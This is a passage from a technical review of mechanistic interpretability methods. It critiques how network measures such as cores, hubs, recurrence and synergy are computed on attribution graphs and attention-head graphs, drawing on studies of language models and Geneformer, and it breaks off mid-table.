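Averaging graphs before measuring influence can create influence that was absent on every prompt. For example, on one prompt, feature *y* gets all its input from feature *x*, but the output gets nothing from *y*. On another prompt, *y* gets nothing from *x*, but the output gets all its input from *y*. The influence of *x* on the output is zero on both prompts. In the averaged graph, both edges have a weight of 0.5, so *x* has an influence of 0.25 through a path that didn't exist on either prompt.

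### A core that no prompt contains

The same can happen with cores. Nodes A, B, C and D are in four successive layers, and each of three prompts contributes two separate edges.

| Prompt | Edges | Highest core |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A to B, C to D | 1-core |
| 2 | A to C, B to D | 1-core |
| 3 | A to D, B to C | 1-core |
| Union | all six | 3-core |

In the union, each node is connected to the other three, so the four nodes form a 3-core. Computing the core number for each prompt's graph and then averaging gives 1. Keeping only edges that occur on at least two prompts leaves no edges.

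If the analyst averages weights instead, the result depends on whether pruning happens before or after averaging. Suppose each of the six edges has a weight of 0.6 on its own prompt and zero on the other two, for an average of 0.2. Pruning each graph at a cut-off of 0.3 before averaging keeps all six edges, while applying the same cut-off to the averages removes them all.

Unions also get denser as prompts are added, even without any special structure. If 40 features appear in every graph, and any two of them have an independent 5% chance of sharing an edge in each graph, a feature has on average about 2 neighbours in one graph, 16 in the union of ten graphs and 36 in the union of fifty, out of a possible 39. The size of a core in a union therefore depends partly on how many prompts the analyst used, and two tasks are comparable only if they have the same number of prompts. The analyst can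 reduce this effect by recording how many prompts each edge occurs on and dropping the rare edges. Requiring an edge to occur in at least five of the fifty graphs lowers the average from 36 neighbours to 4.

### Matching features across prompts

Merging graphs requires a rule for which nodes count as the same. If all the graphs use the same transcoder, features are fairly easy to match because each one keeps its layer and index on every prompt. Token positions are harder to match because the fifth token of one sentence has no natural counterpart in another. The analyst can ignore position or match tokens by their role, such as the last token before the answer. Matching by role works best on prompts designed for it, such as the probe prompts in *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, which keep the answer in the same position.

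Exact matching can also miss a recurring concept when feature splitting spreads it across several features, as with the "say 'during'" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Grouping related features before matching fixes this, but large groups recur partly because they have many members. If ten features each have an independent 10% chance of appearing in a graph, at least one appears in about 65% of graphs.

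Error nodes shouldn't be matched across graphs. Every graph may have one at layer 5, but its content differs from prompt to prompt, so merging them would create a permanent hub out of unrelated information. The analyst also has to decide whether to merge output nodes. Paths to "Austin" and "Paris" end at different nodes, and merging those nodes gives all the graphs a common endpoint that the analyst added.

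### Signs, sizes and strong prompts

Signed weights can cancel across prompts, just as they can across token positions. This is mainly a problem for patching scores, where both the change in activation and the gradient can change sign. In attribution graphs, activations are never negative, and the part of a virtual weight that runs directly through the residual stream has the same sign on every prompt, so only the routes through attention heads can change an edge's sign.

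Wu and colleagues found a circuit on one prompt and patched it to encourage plural verbs, but the same intervention encouraged singular verbs on another prompt. An analyst can detect such reversals by reporting the share of prompts on which each weight is positive.

Large graphs also influence the combined result more than small ones. In *DifFRACT*, pruned graphs have a median of 310 nodes when the target is an image feature and 493 when it is a text feature, even though the text graphs are smaller before pruning. A union of both kinds would draw more of its nodes from the text graphs, and a given feature would be more likely to appear in them. Ranking features within each graph before averaging reduces the effect of graph size on hub scores, but it doesn't change how likely a feature is to be present.

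Prompts with a strong effect on the output also dominate an average of raw scores. Wu and colleagues found that when the output changes more between the clean and corrupted prompts, most of the increase in scores goes to edges that already score highly. When the output changes little, importance is spread more evenly across edges. An averaged graph may therefore look more concentrated on a few edges than most of the individual graphs do. Dividing each prompt's scores by the sum of their absolute values gives every prompt the same weight in the average.

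### Rewarding breadth or peak

The choice between a feature that matters a little everywhere and one that matters a lot in one place can be made explicit. Friedman and Song (2026), in *Circuit-Diff*, look for features tied to a fact by editing the fact in the model, for example moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome, and comparing the attribution graphs before and after. Their software can pool a feature's scores over several phrasings of the same fact, although they haven't evaluated this tool. It works in four steps:

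1. Add up the feature's scores over all token positions in a prompt.
2. Divide the sum by the median for that prompt.
3. Discard features whose activity rises on some prompts and falls on others.
4. Combine the remaining scores with a power mean.

For a feature with score $\Phi_i(p)$ on prompt $p$, the power mean over $m$ prompts is

$$\left(\frac{1}{m}\sum_p \Phi_i(p)^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}.$$

An exponent $\rho$ of 1 gives the ordinary average. Friedman and Song use 1/2 to favor breadth and 2 to favor a high peak. Their scores measure how a feature's role changes after an edit, but the same formula can be applied to the degrees of *h* and *g*.

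| Exponent | *h* | *g* |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (breadth) | 2 | 0.15 |
| 1 (average) | 2 | 1.5 |
| 2 (peak) | 2 | 4.7 |

Feature *g* overtakes *h* at an exponent of about 1.14, so a small move away from the ordinary average can change the top hub.

Dividing by the median can matter as much as the exponent. If the median degree is 5 in the graph that contains *g* and 1 in the other nine, the peak score of *g* falls to 0.95 and that of *h* only to 1.9, so *h* ranks first under both rules. The third step gets stricter as the number of prompts grows. A feature with a 5% chance of moving the wrong way on each prompt has a 60% chance of being kept after ten prompts and less than a 1% chance after a hundred. This step could easily remove a hub whose role depends on context.

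### The prompts determine what can recur

The mix of prompts in a sample limits how often any feature can recur across graphs. If a third of the prompts are about cities, a feature that responds only to cities can appear in at most a third of the graphs, however central it is in them. If 90% of the prompts come from one template, a feature's presence in most graphs mostly reflects that template.

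The split between templates that Wu and colleagues found in GPT-2 Small also appeared in Pythia-160m and on two other tasks. It is therefore safer to compute recurrence within each template and then compare the templates. Wu and colleagues also raise the possibility of defining a task as the set of prompts that use the same circuit. This could help predict the effect of an intervention, but it would make recurrence true by definition.

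High recurrence may also reflect general-purpose parts of the model. Wu and colleagues tested whether models trained to have few nonzero weights would use one circuit for all templates. As the models got sparser, circuits for different templates overlapped more. But circuits for different tasks also overlapped more, reaching about the same level as the overlap between templates on one of the tasks. Without the comparison between tasks, the increased overlap between templates would have looked like evidence of a shared mechanism for the task.

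### Several circuits for one task

Variation between prompts is only part of the problem. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found very different circuits for the same task on the same data. They started from the mask-based method of Yu and colleagues and penalised the search for reusing edges from earlier circuits:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{overlap}} = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e \in R} \sigma(l_e).$$

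Here $R$ is the set of edges already used, $|E|$ is the number of edges in the full graph, and $\sigma(l_e)$ is a number between 0 and 1 that rises as the search moves toward keeping edge $e$. The method deletes all edges outside a circuit instead of patching them, so each circuit has to work on its own.

On the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2, two circuits of 1,158 and 1,289 edges both chose the right name every time. They shared only 96 edges, an overlap of 4.1%. Chen and colleagues call this close to chance, although random sets of these sizes would share about 46 edges. Eight other benchmarks gave similar results, with overlaps between 5% and 11%.

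Repeating the search 20 times produced circuits with 929 edges on average, but their union had 7,382 edges, and only 11 edges occurred in all 20 circuits. Nodes in the union have about eight times as many connections on average as nodes in a typical circuit, so a core found in the union could be much larger than any single circuit needs.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the circuits don't converge on a common core, but the small intersection is weak evidence for this because it only includes edges that occur in all 20 runs. An edge with a 90% chance of appearing in each run would have only a 12% chance of appearing in every one. Random edge sets of the same size would almost never have an edge common to all 20, and their union would contain about 14,000 edges. The real circuits therefore overlap much more than random sets would, even though the search penalised overlap. The 11 common edges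 are also enough on their own to produce the right name over 90% of the time.

Three of those edges are enough for 86.7% accuracy. They form a chain from the input through the first MLP block and one late attention head to the output. When Chen and colleagues removed them from the circuits they had already found, average accuracy fell to 52.3%, about as good as guessing. When they searched again without those edges, they found no circuit with an accuracy above 80%.

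They then split the prompts into two templates by the order of the names. The answer is the first name in the sentence in one template, as in the example about Mary and John at the shop, and the second name in the other. Searching on each template separately, however, produced accurate, sparse circuits without any of the three edges. The chain was essential only for a circuit that had to handle both templates.

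However, the separate circuits may be doing an easier task. Within one template the answer is always in the same place, so a circuit could succeed by, for example, copying the first name without working out which name occurs twice. The pooled prompts rule out this shortcut. Running each template's circuit on the other template would test this. If a circuit fails there, the chain may be part of the real solution after all.

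The amount of agreement also depends on how much of the model's behaviour a circuit has to preserve. Chen and colleagues used Edge Pruning, another mask-based method, to compare circuits that only had to choose the right name with circuits that had to match the model's predictions over the whole vocabulary. The name-only circuits averaged 320 edges, 35 of them common to all runs. The full-vocabulary circuits averaged 498 edges, with 226 in common.

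Chen and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation for why many different circuits can each be sufficient in isolation. If each edge contributes a little to the output, a large model has so many possible sets of edges that some very different sets will add up to nearly the same total. As long as the right answer leads by a clear margin, all of these sets will produce it. This doesn't show that the intact model switches between circuits, since all the edges are active in an ordinary run. Attribution graphs describe that ordinary run, so the existence of alternative circuits doesn't by itself imply that the graphs will vary from prompt to prompt.

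### Recurring features in concept-targeted graphs

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) directly studied recurrence across prompts in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*. They traced attribution graphs back from a linear probe instead of from the next token. A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads a concept from the model's activations, so all the graphs for a concept at a given layer explain the same kind of score, even when the model would continue the prompts with different words. They studied toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness, using 100 prompts for each.

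The graphs differed considerably from prompt to prompt, but the features that best predicted the probe's score appeared in them 6 to 21 times as often as a random feature. Palit and colleagues interpret this as many circuits that share one core, and they present it as a replication of Chen and colleagues' work. However, Chen and colleagues repeated the search on the same prompts, whereas Palit and colleagues changed the prompts and kept the method fixed.

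The enrichment is also partly a result of how Palit and colleagues chose the features. They used ridge regression to predict the probe's score from the presence or absence of each feature. Ridge regression shrinks coefficients towards zero, and it shrinks those of rare features the most. With their penalty and 100 prompts, and assuming uncorrelated features coded as 0 or 1, the coefficient shrinks by 29% for a feature present in half the graphs and by 91% for a feature present in only one. The top predictors would therefore tend to be common features even if the model had no shared core. Palit and colleagues also appear to have used the same prompts to choose the features and to count how often they recurred.

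A feature can be many times as common as a random feature and still be absent from most graphs. Three of the most informative truthfulness features each appear in the graphs for only 14 to 21 of the 100 prompts. One of them responds to place names, and the prompts include many statements about which country a city is in.

Other features seem to recur because of the dataset. One reasoning feature, present in 71 graphs, responds to comparisons such as "formal or casual", a common form of question in the reasoning dataset. The most informative sentiment feature is present in 87 of 100 graphs, but it responds almost equally to positive and negative reviews. Palit and colleagues conclude that it detects the style of film reviews. The same feature is one of the two strongest in the toxicity graphs, where they say it detects expletives and slurs. Those descriptions are hard to reconcile, and a label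 based on one set of prompts may not fit another.

A feature can also recur because of the method. Friedman and Song compared the top features for 25 factual edits. One feature appeared in four edits, all of them about France, as they would expect if it represented knowledge about the country. Two others appeared in 11 and 12 edits, although the facts were unrelated and the features had no clear meaning. Friedman and Song suspect that at least one of these two tracks the editing itself, and they advise readers to discount such features. Ranking features by recurrence alone would place these two above the France feature.

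### Is a recurring set a core?

Palit and colleagues use "core" to mean a set of features that occur often. In network analysis, the members of a core must also be densely connected, and the recurrence figures contain no information about edges. Two features could each appear in half the graphs but never in the same one. The two strongest toxicity features each appear in about half the graphs, and no edge can run between them because both are in the first layer. They could belong to the same *k*-core only through neighbours in later layers.

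The simplest test of recurrence would be to choose candidate features on half the prompts and count how often they appear in graphs from the held-out half. The two halves should use different templates, because otherwise a feature that responds only to the template would pass. The connections should also be tested, by checking in each held-out graph whether the candidates have more edges among themselves than other features from the same layers with similar degrees.

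Resampling shows how much the set of selected features depends on particular prompts. The analyst draws a new sample of prompts with replacement and chooses the features again. After many repetitions, the analyst can report how often each feature was selected. If the prompts come from a few templates, resampling whole templates is better, because a hundred versions of one sentence provide much less evidence than a hundred different sentences. Méloux and colleagues suggest treating the resampled circuits as a rough distribution over possible graphs. An analyst could then report the share of those graphs in which the candidates form a core, instead of measuring one merged graph.

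The third test shuffles features between prompts. What it can detect depends on what the shuffle preserves:

- **Recurrence.** Replace each feature in a graph with a random feature from the same layer that was active on the same prompt, whether or not pruning kept it. This preserves the size of every graph. If the real features still recur more often, the reason isn't simply that they are active on most text.
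- **Appearing together.** If one graph has feature *p* but not *q*, and another has *q* but not *p*, swap them. Repeated swaps preserve the size of each graph and the number of graphs each feature appears in. Two features that each appear in 50 of 100 graphs should then appear together in about 25.
- **A core in the union.** Keep the wiring of each graph but shuffle which features occupy its nodes, then merge the shuffled graphs and measure the core again. Repeating this gives the core size to expect from merging alone.

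The four-node example shows why the last shuffle is necessary. Four nodes can be divided into two pairs in only three ways. If each of three prompts' graphs is one of these pairings, chosen at random, there is a 22% chance that all three pairings appear and their union is a complete graph. A 3-core in the union would therefore not be unusual, even though no single prompt's graph has more than a 1-core.

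## Can a prompt-independent graph be measured instead?

Merging graphs from different prompts can create a core that none of the individual graphs has. An alternative is to build one graph for the whole model. Researchers have built such graphs from the weights between transcoder features, from the effects of ablating every feature in a layer, and from the weights and activity of attention heads. Only the graphs computed purely from weights are independent of the input, and they include many connections that the model never uses.

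### Virtual weights and interference

For a cross-layer transcoder, Ameisen and colleagues define the virtual weight from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ as

$$V_{st} = \Big\langle \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} d_s^{\,\ell},\; e_t \Big\rangle ,$$

the dot product of everything the source writes before the target's layer with the target's encoder vector. Unlike the weights in an attribution graph, it omits whatever attention heads carry between token positions, so a feature that mainly informs later tokens could look isolated.

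Interference is a more serious problem. Millions of features share a residual stream with far fewer dimensions, so nearly every pair has a nonzero weight. Some of these weights are large even though the two features never fire together, so the connection has no effect. If all the vectors had length 1 and pointed in random directions in a 1,000-dimensional stream, a typical weight would be about 0.03. But a feature with 10 million possible targets would have more than 15,000 accidental weights above 0.1 in magnitude, and a real connection of 0.1 could not be distinguished from these by its weight alone.

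Ameisen and colleagues found this pattern in their 18-layer model, where many of the largest virtual weights of a "say a game name" feature led to features with no clear relation to games. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) write in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* that their team turned to attribution graphs mainly to avoid interference.

Discarding small virtual weights doesn't remove the interference. A later note on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread compares the size of virtual weights with their effect on the model's training loss. Helpful and harmful weights both occur at every size. The note also proposes ranking weights by "effectiveness", an estimate of how much each one affects the function the model computes. This ranking identifies some of the interference.

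Hub rankings have a further problem, because the scale of a virtual weight is partly arbitrary. If we multiply a feature's encoder vector and threshold by 10 and divide its decoder vectors by 10, the transcoder gives the same output. But the feature's incoming virtual weights become ten times as large and its outgoing ones a tenth as large, so its degree at any fixed cut-off can change. An analyst can rescale every feature to have the same typical activation, but that requires data.

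### Restricting the graph to one domain

One way to reduce interference is to keep only features that are active on a narrow set of prompts. Ameisen and colleagues used the 10,000 prompts of the form "calc: a+b=" with numbers from 0 to 99, and kept features that were active on at least 10 of them. In the 18-layer model, 2,931 features are prominent on these prompts. That leaves about 4 million feature pairs, compared with about 50 trillion for a transcoder with 10 million features.

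Most of the remaining edges made sense. Features that detect one of the two numbers feed "lookup table" features, such as one for a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. These feed features for properties of the sum, such as ending in 5, which then promote the answer.

The lookup step is necessary whatever the model learned. A feature's input before its threshold is a sum of contributions from the two numbers, so its inputs on 1+4 and 2+3 have the same total as its inputs on 1+3 and 2+4. A feature that fires on both 1+4 and 2+3 must therefore also fire on at least one of 1+3 and 2+4, neither of which equals 5. Since no feature can detect "the sum is 5" directly from the two numbers, any intermediate layer that shows up in a network measure here is partly due to a property of the units.

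The restricted graph covers all the addition prompts at once, but a hub in it may not be a hub for other tasks. Some interference can also remain, because the graph could include both a feature that fires only on sums below 20 and one that fires only on sums above 180, although they are never active together. Outside such narrow domains, Ameisen and colleagues could interpret a few connections, such as those from features for specific kinds of harm to a general "harmful requests" feature, but they found most global connections hard to understand.

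### Why co-activation filters lose inhibition

The other remedy is to weight each connection by how often its two features fire together. Ameisen and colleagues use target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA):

$$V^{\text{TWERA}}_{st} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_t\, a_s]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}\, V_{st},$$

where $a_s$ and $a_t$ are the activations of the source and target, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over many tokens. If the features never fire together, the score is zero. For the "say a game name" feature, this removed many unrelated connections and kept sensible ones, such as a link to an "Ultimate frisbee" feature.

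It also removes the strongest inhibition. If a source switches its target off whenever it fires, the two are never active together, so a virtual weight of −5 gets a score of zero. A weight of −1 that only weakens the target would still be kept. Attribution graphs also miss inhibition that switches the target off completely.

The activation factor can also affect a score more than the virtual weight does. A virtual weight of 0.01 multiplied by an activation factor of 40 scores 0.4, while a weight of 2 multiplied by 0.1 scores 0.2. Ameisen and colleagues saw many extremely small virtual weights with high TWERA scores, and *Circuit Insights* points out that the scores depend on the dataset. A simpler version of the measure, which counts only whether the target is active, is close to an average of attribution graphs over many tokens, without the paths through attention. An analyst who uses it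 is therefore still combining prompts, and the dataset's text helps determine which features become hubs.

### Ablating every feature in a layer

Ablation can detect inhibition, because a silenced target may become active once its suppressor is removed. It also measures real effects in the model, including those that pass through attention. The largest ablation trace is in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (Kendiukhov, 2026), which studies Geneformer, an 18-layer transformer whose tokens are the genes active in a single cell. The features come from sparse autoencoders, with 4,608 per layer.

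The trace covers the 4,065 features at layer 5 that were active often enough:

1. Set one feature to zero and run the rest of the model on 20 cells.
2. Record the change in every feature at layers 6, 11 and 17.
3. Divide each target's average change by the standard deviation of its changes, which gives the effect size $d$.
4. Keep an edge if $d$ is above 0.5 in absolute value and the change has the same sign in more than 70% of the cells.

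This gave 1,393,850 edges. The rule combines inputs before building the graph, and it favours steady effects over large ones. If a target changes by 0.001 on average with a standard deviation of 0.001, its $d$ is 1 and it can become an edge. If it changes by 5 in four cells and not at all in the other sixteen, its average change is 1 and the standard deviation is 2, so its $d$ of 0.5 is too low. It also fails the consistency test. The rule therefore tends to exclude strong links that depend on context.

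Some of the edges are probably noise. Of about 56 million possible pairs, 2.5% became edges. If a target's changes were normally distributed around zero, nearly 4% of targets would pass the effect-size test by chance in a sample of 20 cells, though fewer would also pass the consistency test. The actual number of chance edges is hard to estimate because many targets never change and so cannot pass. With 200 cells, the number of chance edges would be negligible.

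An earlier trace of the same model, in *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (Kendiukhov, 2026), used 200 cells but covered only 30 features per layer, chosen because they matched known biology. The table compares the two traces at layer 5.

| | Hand-picked features | All active features |
|---|---|---|
| Source features | 30 | 4,065 |
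| Cells | 200 | 20 |
| Later layers measured | 12 | 3 |
| Edges | 41,684 | 1,393,850 |
| Edges per source | 1,389 | 343 |
| Edges per source and layer measured | 116 | 114 |
| Most edges from one source | 4,703 | 2,138 |

The exhaustive study describes its result as a 27-fold expansion over 52,116 edges from 30 features. The earlier study gives 52,116 as the total for 120 features at four layers, although its layer-by-layer counts add to 164,872. Kendiukhov suggests the smaller sample of cells may explain why the exhaustive trace found fewer edges per feature. The number of layers measured is a better explanation, since the edges per feature are nearly equal in the two studies when divided by that number.

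The hand-picked features were therefore about as well connected as the average feature, but they did not include the largest hubs. The most connected feature in the exhaustive trace has 713 edges per measured layer, compared with 392 for the most connected hand-picked feature. Eight of the twenty largest hubs match no known biological pathway, so a search limited to annotated features would have missed them.

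### A heavy tail, observed but not tested

In the exhaustive trace, 72 features (1.8%) have more than 1,000 edges. Kendiukhov calls the distribution heavy-tailed and "reminiscent" of scale-free networks, in which the number of connections per node follows a power law and a few hubs have far more connections than most nodes. Kendiukhov doesn't fit a power law to the counts or compare them with a null model.

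The published counts suggest that the tail isn't heavy. A heavy tail falls more slowly than an exponential distribution, but an exponential distribution with the same average would put about 220 features above 1,000 edges, roughly three times the 72 in the trace. Under a power law, each doubling of the threshold would remove the same proportion of features. Here 759 features have more than 500 edges, 72 have more than 1,000 and 2 have more than 2,000, so the first doubling leaves about a tenth of the features and the second about a thirty-sixth of those. The 72 features have only 6–7% of all edges. Some features are clearly better connected than others, but these figures don't support a scale-free network.

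The differences could also reflect how often features fire. A feature that fires on many genes in every cell has more chances to produce a consistent effect than one that rarely fires. Comparing each hub with equally active features would test this.

The earlier trace shows how much a feature's layer affects its number of edges. The five largest hubs are all at layer 0, and Kendiukhov describes such features as broadcast nodes. But a layer-0 feature can reach 17 later layers, while a layer-15 feature can reach only 2. The average number of edges per layer reached is 145 from layer 0 and 307 from layer 15. The study also labels 80% of edges "inhibitory" because ablating the source lowers the target, although in the usual sense those sources support their targets.

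The exhaustive study also tested whether features are redundant, which would make single ablations understate their importance. Ablating three related features together gave an effect size 0.59 times the sum of the three separate ones, and for pairs the ratio was 0.74. Effect sizes don't add up even when the underlying effects do, because the standard deviation grows too. If the underlying effects add, are equally strong and vary independently, the expected ratios are 0.58 for three features and 0.71 for two. The data are therefore consistent with little or no redundancy, although Kendiukhov interprets them as showing redundancy.

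### What carries over to language models

The procedure would work on any transformer with trained features, but the computing time grows quickly. For Geneformer, tracing one layer of a model with 316 million parameters took 17.7 hours on one laptop-class chip. At the same speed, testing 10 million features on 20 prompts each would take about five years.

The consistency rule carries over less well. All 20 cells came from one laboratory cell line, so they were unusually similar. In the earlier study, Kendiukhov kept the same model and autoencoders but replaced this cell line with cells of 88 types. The average number of edges from a layer-0 feature to layer 5 fell from 236 to 75. Kendiukhov attributes the drop to a mismatch with the features, which were chosen using the original cell line, but more varied inputs would also make effects less consistent. Ordinary text is even more varied. A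 feature for Texas is inactive on nearly all of 20 random prompts, so the rule would mostly keep features that matter for any text.

The identity of the hubs shouldn't carry over at all. The largest hub in Geneformer was a feature for organising the Golgi apparatus, a part of the cell, but it became a feature for histone modification when Kendiukhov switched to autoencoders trained on more kinds of tissue.

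Ablation edges include indirect effects. An edge from layer 5 to layer 17 may represent an effect that passes through features at layer 6, and the trace contains no edges between the targets. Betweenness is therefore not meaningful on such a graph, although out-degree is.

### Connectomes of attention heads

Attention heads are fixed parts of the model, so a graph over them needs no trained features. In November 2026, Li and colleagues built two such graphs for each model they studied. The first uses only weights. One of its components measures how strongly the output of head $A$ can affect what a later head $B$ looks for:

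$$\lVert W_{OV}^{A}\, W_{QK}^{B} \rVert_F .$$

Here $W_{OV}^A$ describes what $A$ writes for a given input, $W_{QK}^B$ describes how $B$ distributes its attention, and the norm is the square root of the sum of squared entries. Similar terms cover the positions $B$ can attend to and the information it copies. The edge weight is the sum of the three terms.

The second graph is based on the heads' activity. Li and colleagues ran the model on ordinary text and recorded the length of each head's output vector at every token. They removed the part of these lengths that follows the overall size of the residual stream, since all heads read from it, and correlated what remained for every pair of heads. They then divided the heads into communities by maximising modularity and compared the results with several permutation null models.

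Their first test used a known grouping in Llama 3.1 8B, whose heads share key and value weights in groups of four (grouped-query attention). On average, 79.5% of a group's heads fell into the same community, compared with 68.5% when the researchers shuffled heads within each layer. The difference is about 16 standard deviations of the shuffled results, too large to be luck, but the method recovers only part of the grouping.

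A second test used the 26 heads of the Mary-and-John circuit in GPT-2 Small. About 21 or 22 fell into the main community for their role, compared with about 17 when the role labels were shuffled. Depth may explain some of this difference, because heads with the same role tend to be in nearby layers, and heads in the same layer have strongly correlated activity. Shuffling labels only among heads at similar depths would be a stricter test.

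Neither test concerns hubs, and the weight graph and the activity graph would probably have different hubs. Across all forward pairs of heads, the correlation between the two graphs was 0.075 in Llama, −0.03 in GPT-2 Small and 0.00 in Pythia-160M. It was higher in parts of some models, reaching 0.40 in Pythia's early layers.

The activity graph isn't causal, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. Two heads that both respond to commas will be correlated even if neither affects the other. In the grouped-query result, all four heads in a group are in the same layer, so they can't affect one another while processing a token. The edges that let the method recover the groups therefore can't represent direct influence. Conversely, a head whose output always has the same length has no correlation with any other head, even if later heads depend heavily on its output.

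### Synergy and redundancy between heads

In *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026) look for a different relation between heads. They record the length of each head's output vector while a model writes 100 tokens, then measure how much information the current values for a pair of heads give about the pair's next values. Information is *redundant* if either head provides it alone and *synergistic* if it is available only from both together. For example, if a light is on exactly when two switches are in different positions, you need to know both positions to tell whether it is on.

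Averaging over time and prompts gives every pair of heads one synergy score and one redundancy score, and each set of scores becomes an undirected weighted graph. In every model examined, the synergy graph had higher *global efficiency*, the average inverse distance between pairs of nodes. The redundancy graph had higher modularity. Human brain data show the same contrast. Synergistic heads were concentrated in the middle layers, but this pattern was absent early in Pythia-1B's training, so the architecture alone doesn't produce it.

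The network measures are harder to interpret. Every pair of heads has a score, so global efficiency can be high just because the weights are high. Shuffling the same weights among the pairs would show how much of the efficiency depends on their arrangement. The modularity of the redundancy graph could come from heads in the same layer sharing an input, as in Li and colleagues' activity graph.

Two heads may get a positive synergy score without interacting. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) applies the same kind of analysis to school-level maths problems and defines redundancy as the smaller of the two amounts of information that the heads provide alone. Suppose we toss two coins and write down both results. Each coin provides one bit about the record and the pair provides two, so this rule gives one bit of redundancy and one of synergy,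 although the coins are unrelated. When the same formulas are applied over time, two unrelated heads get a synergy score of 0.2 bits if each carries 0.1 bits about its own next value. If Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues used the same rule, some of the heads in their synergistic core could simply be independent of one another.

Both teams also disabled heads, which provides causal evidence. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues found that adding noise to the most synergistic quarter of heads reduced accuracy on maths problems more than adding it to random heads or to the most redundant quarter. Zhang and colleagues found the same order when they removed heads from a Gemma 3 model. The random heads came from a wider range of layers, though, so some of the effect may be due to depth. These experiments test nodes rather than edges. To test an edge, a researcher would have to disable one of the two heads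 it connects and check whether the other's output changes, as Kendiukhov did with features.

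## What have network measures on attribution graphs found so far?

Most published network measurements on attribution graphs come from studies that use them to predict something, such as whether a model's answer is right. Three studies compute similar measures, including density, and all report that the measures are informative, but two disagree about whether concentrated influence is a good sign.

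### Spotting wrong reasoning steps

Language models often solve problems by writing out intermediate steps. Zhao and colleagues tested whether the graph of a wrong step looks different from the graph of a correct one. They used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and three kinds of problem: Boolean logic, arithmetic, and GSM8K, a set of school maths questions in words. Their method has four steps:

1. Replace the model's MLP blocks with per-layer transcoders, with at most 128 features active per layer at each token.
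2. Build an attribution graph at the last token of each reasoning step and prune it to 80% of influence.
3. Summarise the graph as a list of numbers.
4. Train a classifier made of many small decision trees to predict from these numbers whether the step is correct.

The statistics fall into three groups. Global statistics include the number of nodes left after pruning and the probability of the model's top token. Node statistics cover the features' activations, influence and layers. Topological statistics include density, degree, betweenness and path lengths.

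For the logic and arithmetic problems, the researchers kept only steps where a larger model's judgment matched an automatic check. For GSM8K, they used the larger model's judgment alone. They discarded every step after the first mistake in each solution, because a later step can be valid arithmetic on a wrong number.

The main score is AUROC, the chance that the classifier rates a random wrong step as more likely to be wrong than a random correct one. Random guessing scores 50, and a perfect classifier scores 100.

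| Problems | Wrong steps | Best baseline | Graph classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean logic | 0.2% | 58.81 | 75.87 |
| Arithmetic | 1.2% | 76.45 | 92.47 |
| GSM8K | 6.6% | 62.55 | 70.17 |

These are clear improvements, but a score of 92.47 overstates how useful the classifier is when errors are rare. At the threshold that catches 95% of wrong arithmetic steps, the classifier also flags 37% of correct ones. In 10,000 steps with 120 errors, it would catch 114 of the errors and raise about 3,660 false alarms. The Boolean result is based on only about 50 wrong steps in the test set.

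The baselines may also be too weak. The strongest baseline for arithmetic and GSM8K is an untrained formula applied to the output logits. Classifiers trained on the model's raw activations reached only 54 on arithmetic, barely better than guessing. Zhao and colleagues don't report a classifier trained only on which features were active and how strongly, which would show what the graph adds.

The closest test removes one group of statistics at a time on arithmetic. AUROC falls to 88.31 without the node statistics, 89.62 without the global statistics and 90.89 without the topological ones. Topology therefore adds about 1.6 points when the other groups are available. Switching from decision trees to logistic regression lowers AUROC more, by about 3 points. The groups overlap, since density depends on the number of nodes, so topology might still predict well by itself. The node statistics also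 include the influence of error nodes, so the classifier could be relying partly on reconstruction error, the confound discussed earlier.

Another test raises doubts about what the classifier detects. The researchers rebuilt the graphs at the last token of the previous step, before the model had written any of the step being classified. AUROC dropped to 85.95 on arithmetic, which is still high, and stayed about the same on GSM8K, at 70.32. So for word problems, the graph of a mistake is no more informative than a graph from just before it. The classifier may be recognising situations in which the model is likely to fail, or kinds of step that are rarely wrong. The judging instructions for GSM8K counted introductory phrases as correct, so recognising those phrases would raise the score.

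The classifiers also transfer poorly to other kinds of problem:

| Trained on | Tested on Boolean | Tested on arithmetic | Tested on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 75.87 | 69.59 | 44.37 |
| Arithmetic | 61.58 | 92.47 | 57.04 |
| GSM8K | 45.77 | 55.11 | 70.17 |
| All three | 65.18 | 90.51 | 70.62 |

Two of the scores are below 50, so those classifiers rank steps slightly worse than chance. A classifier trained on all three sets does well on arithmetic and GSM8K, but its training data included examples of both. These results give no evidence of a general structure shared by wrong reasoning.

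Zhao and colleagues also tried to correct the model's mistakes by changing individual features. Given 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model computed 5 + 9 = 14 but then multiplied by 7 instead of adding 7 first. The classifier flagged this step, which stood out for its unusually high activation in a late layer. That activation came from a last-layer feature associated with multiplication. When the researchers set the feature to zero, the model added 7 and reached the right answer, 147. In a second example, amplifying a multiplication feature changed a wrong answer of −42 to the correct −41.

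The researchers present these two selected cases as a proof of concept. A last-layer feature affects the output almost directly, so suppressing a multiplication feature there probably makes the model less likely to write "Multiply" whether or not multiplying is a mistake. In addition, the clue in the first case was an activation, which the researchers could have found without measuring any connections.

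### Answers based on retrieved documents

In retrieval-augmented generation, a system searches for relevant documents and adds them to the prompt before the model answers. The model can still answer wrongly when the documents contain the answer. *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (Guo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares the attribution graphs of correct and wrong answers from Llama 3 8B Instruct. The study used three sets of questions that require combining several passages, with 500 correct and 500 wrong answers from each set. Another language model judged whether each answer was correct.

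Their nodes are tokens. They first compute the edges between transcoder features, then add up all the edges that connect each pair of tokens. Six measures summarise each graph:

| Measure | Correct answers compared with wrong ones |
|---|---|
| Longest directed path | Longer |
| Average degree | Higher |
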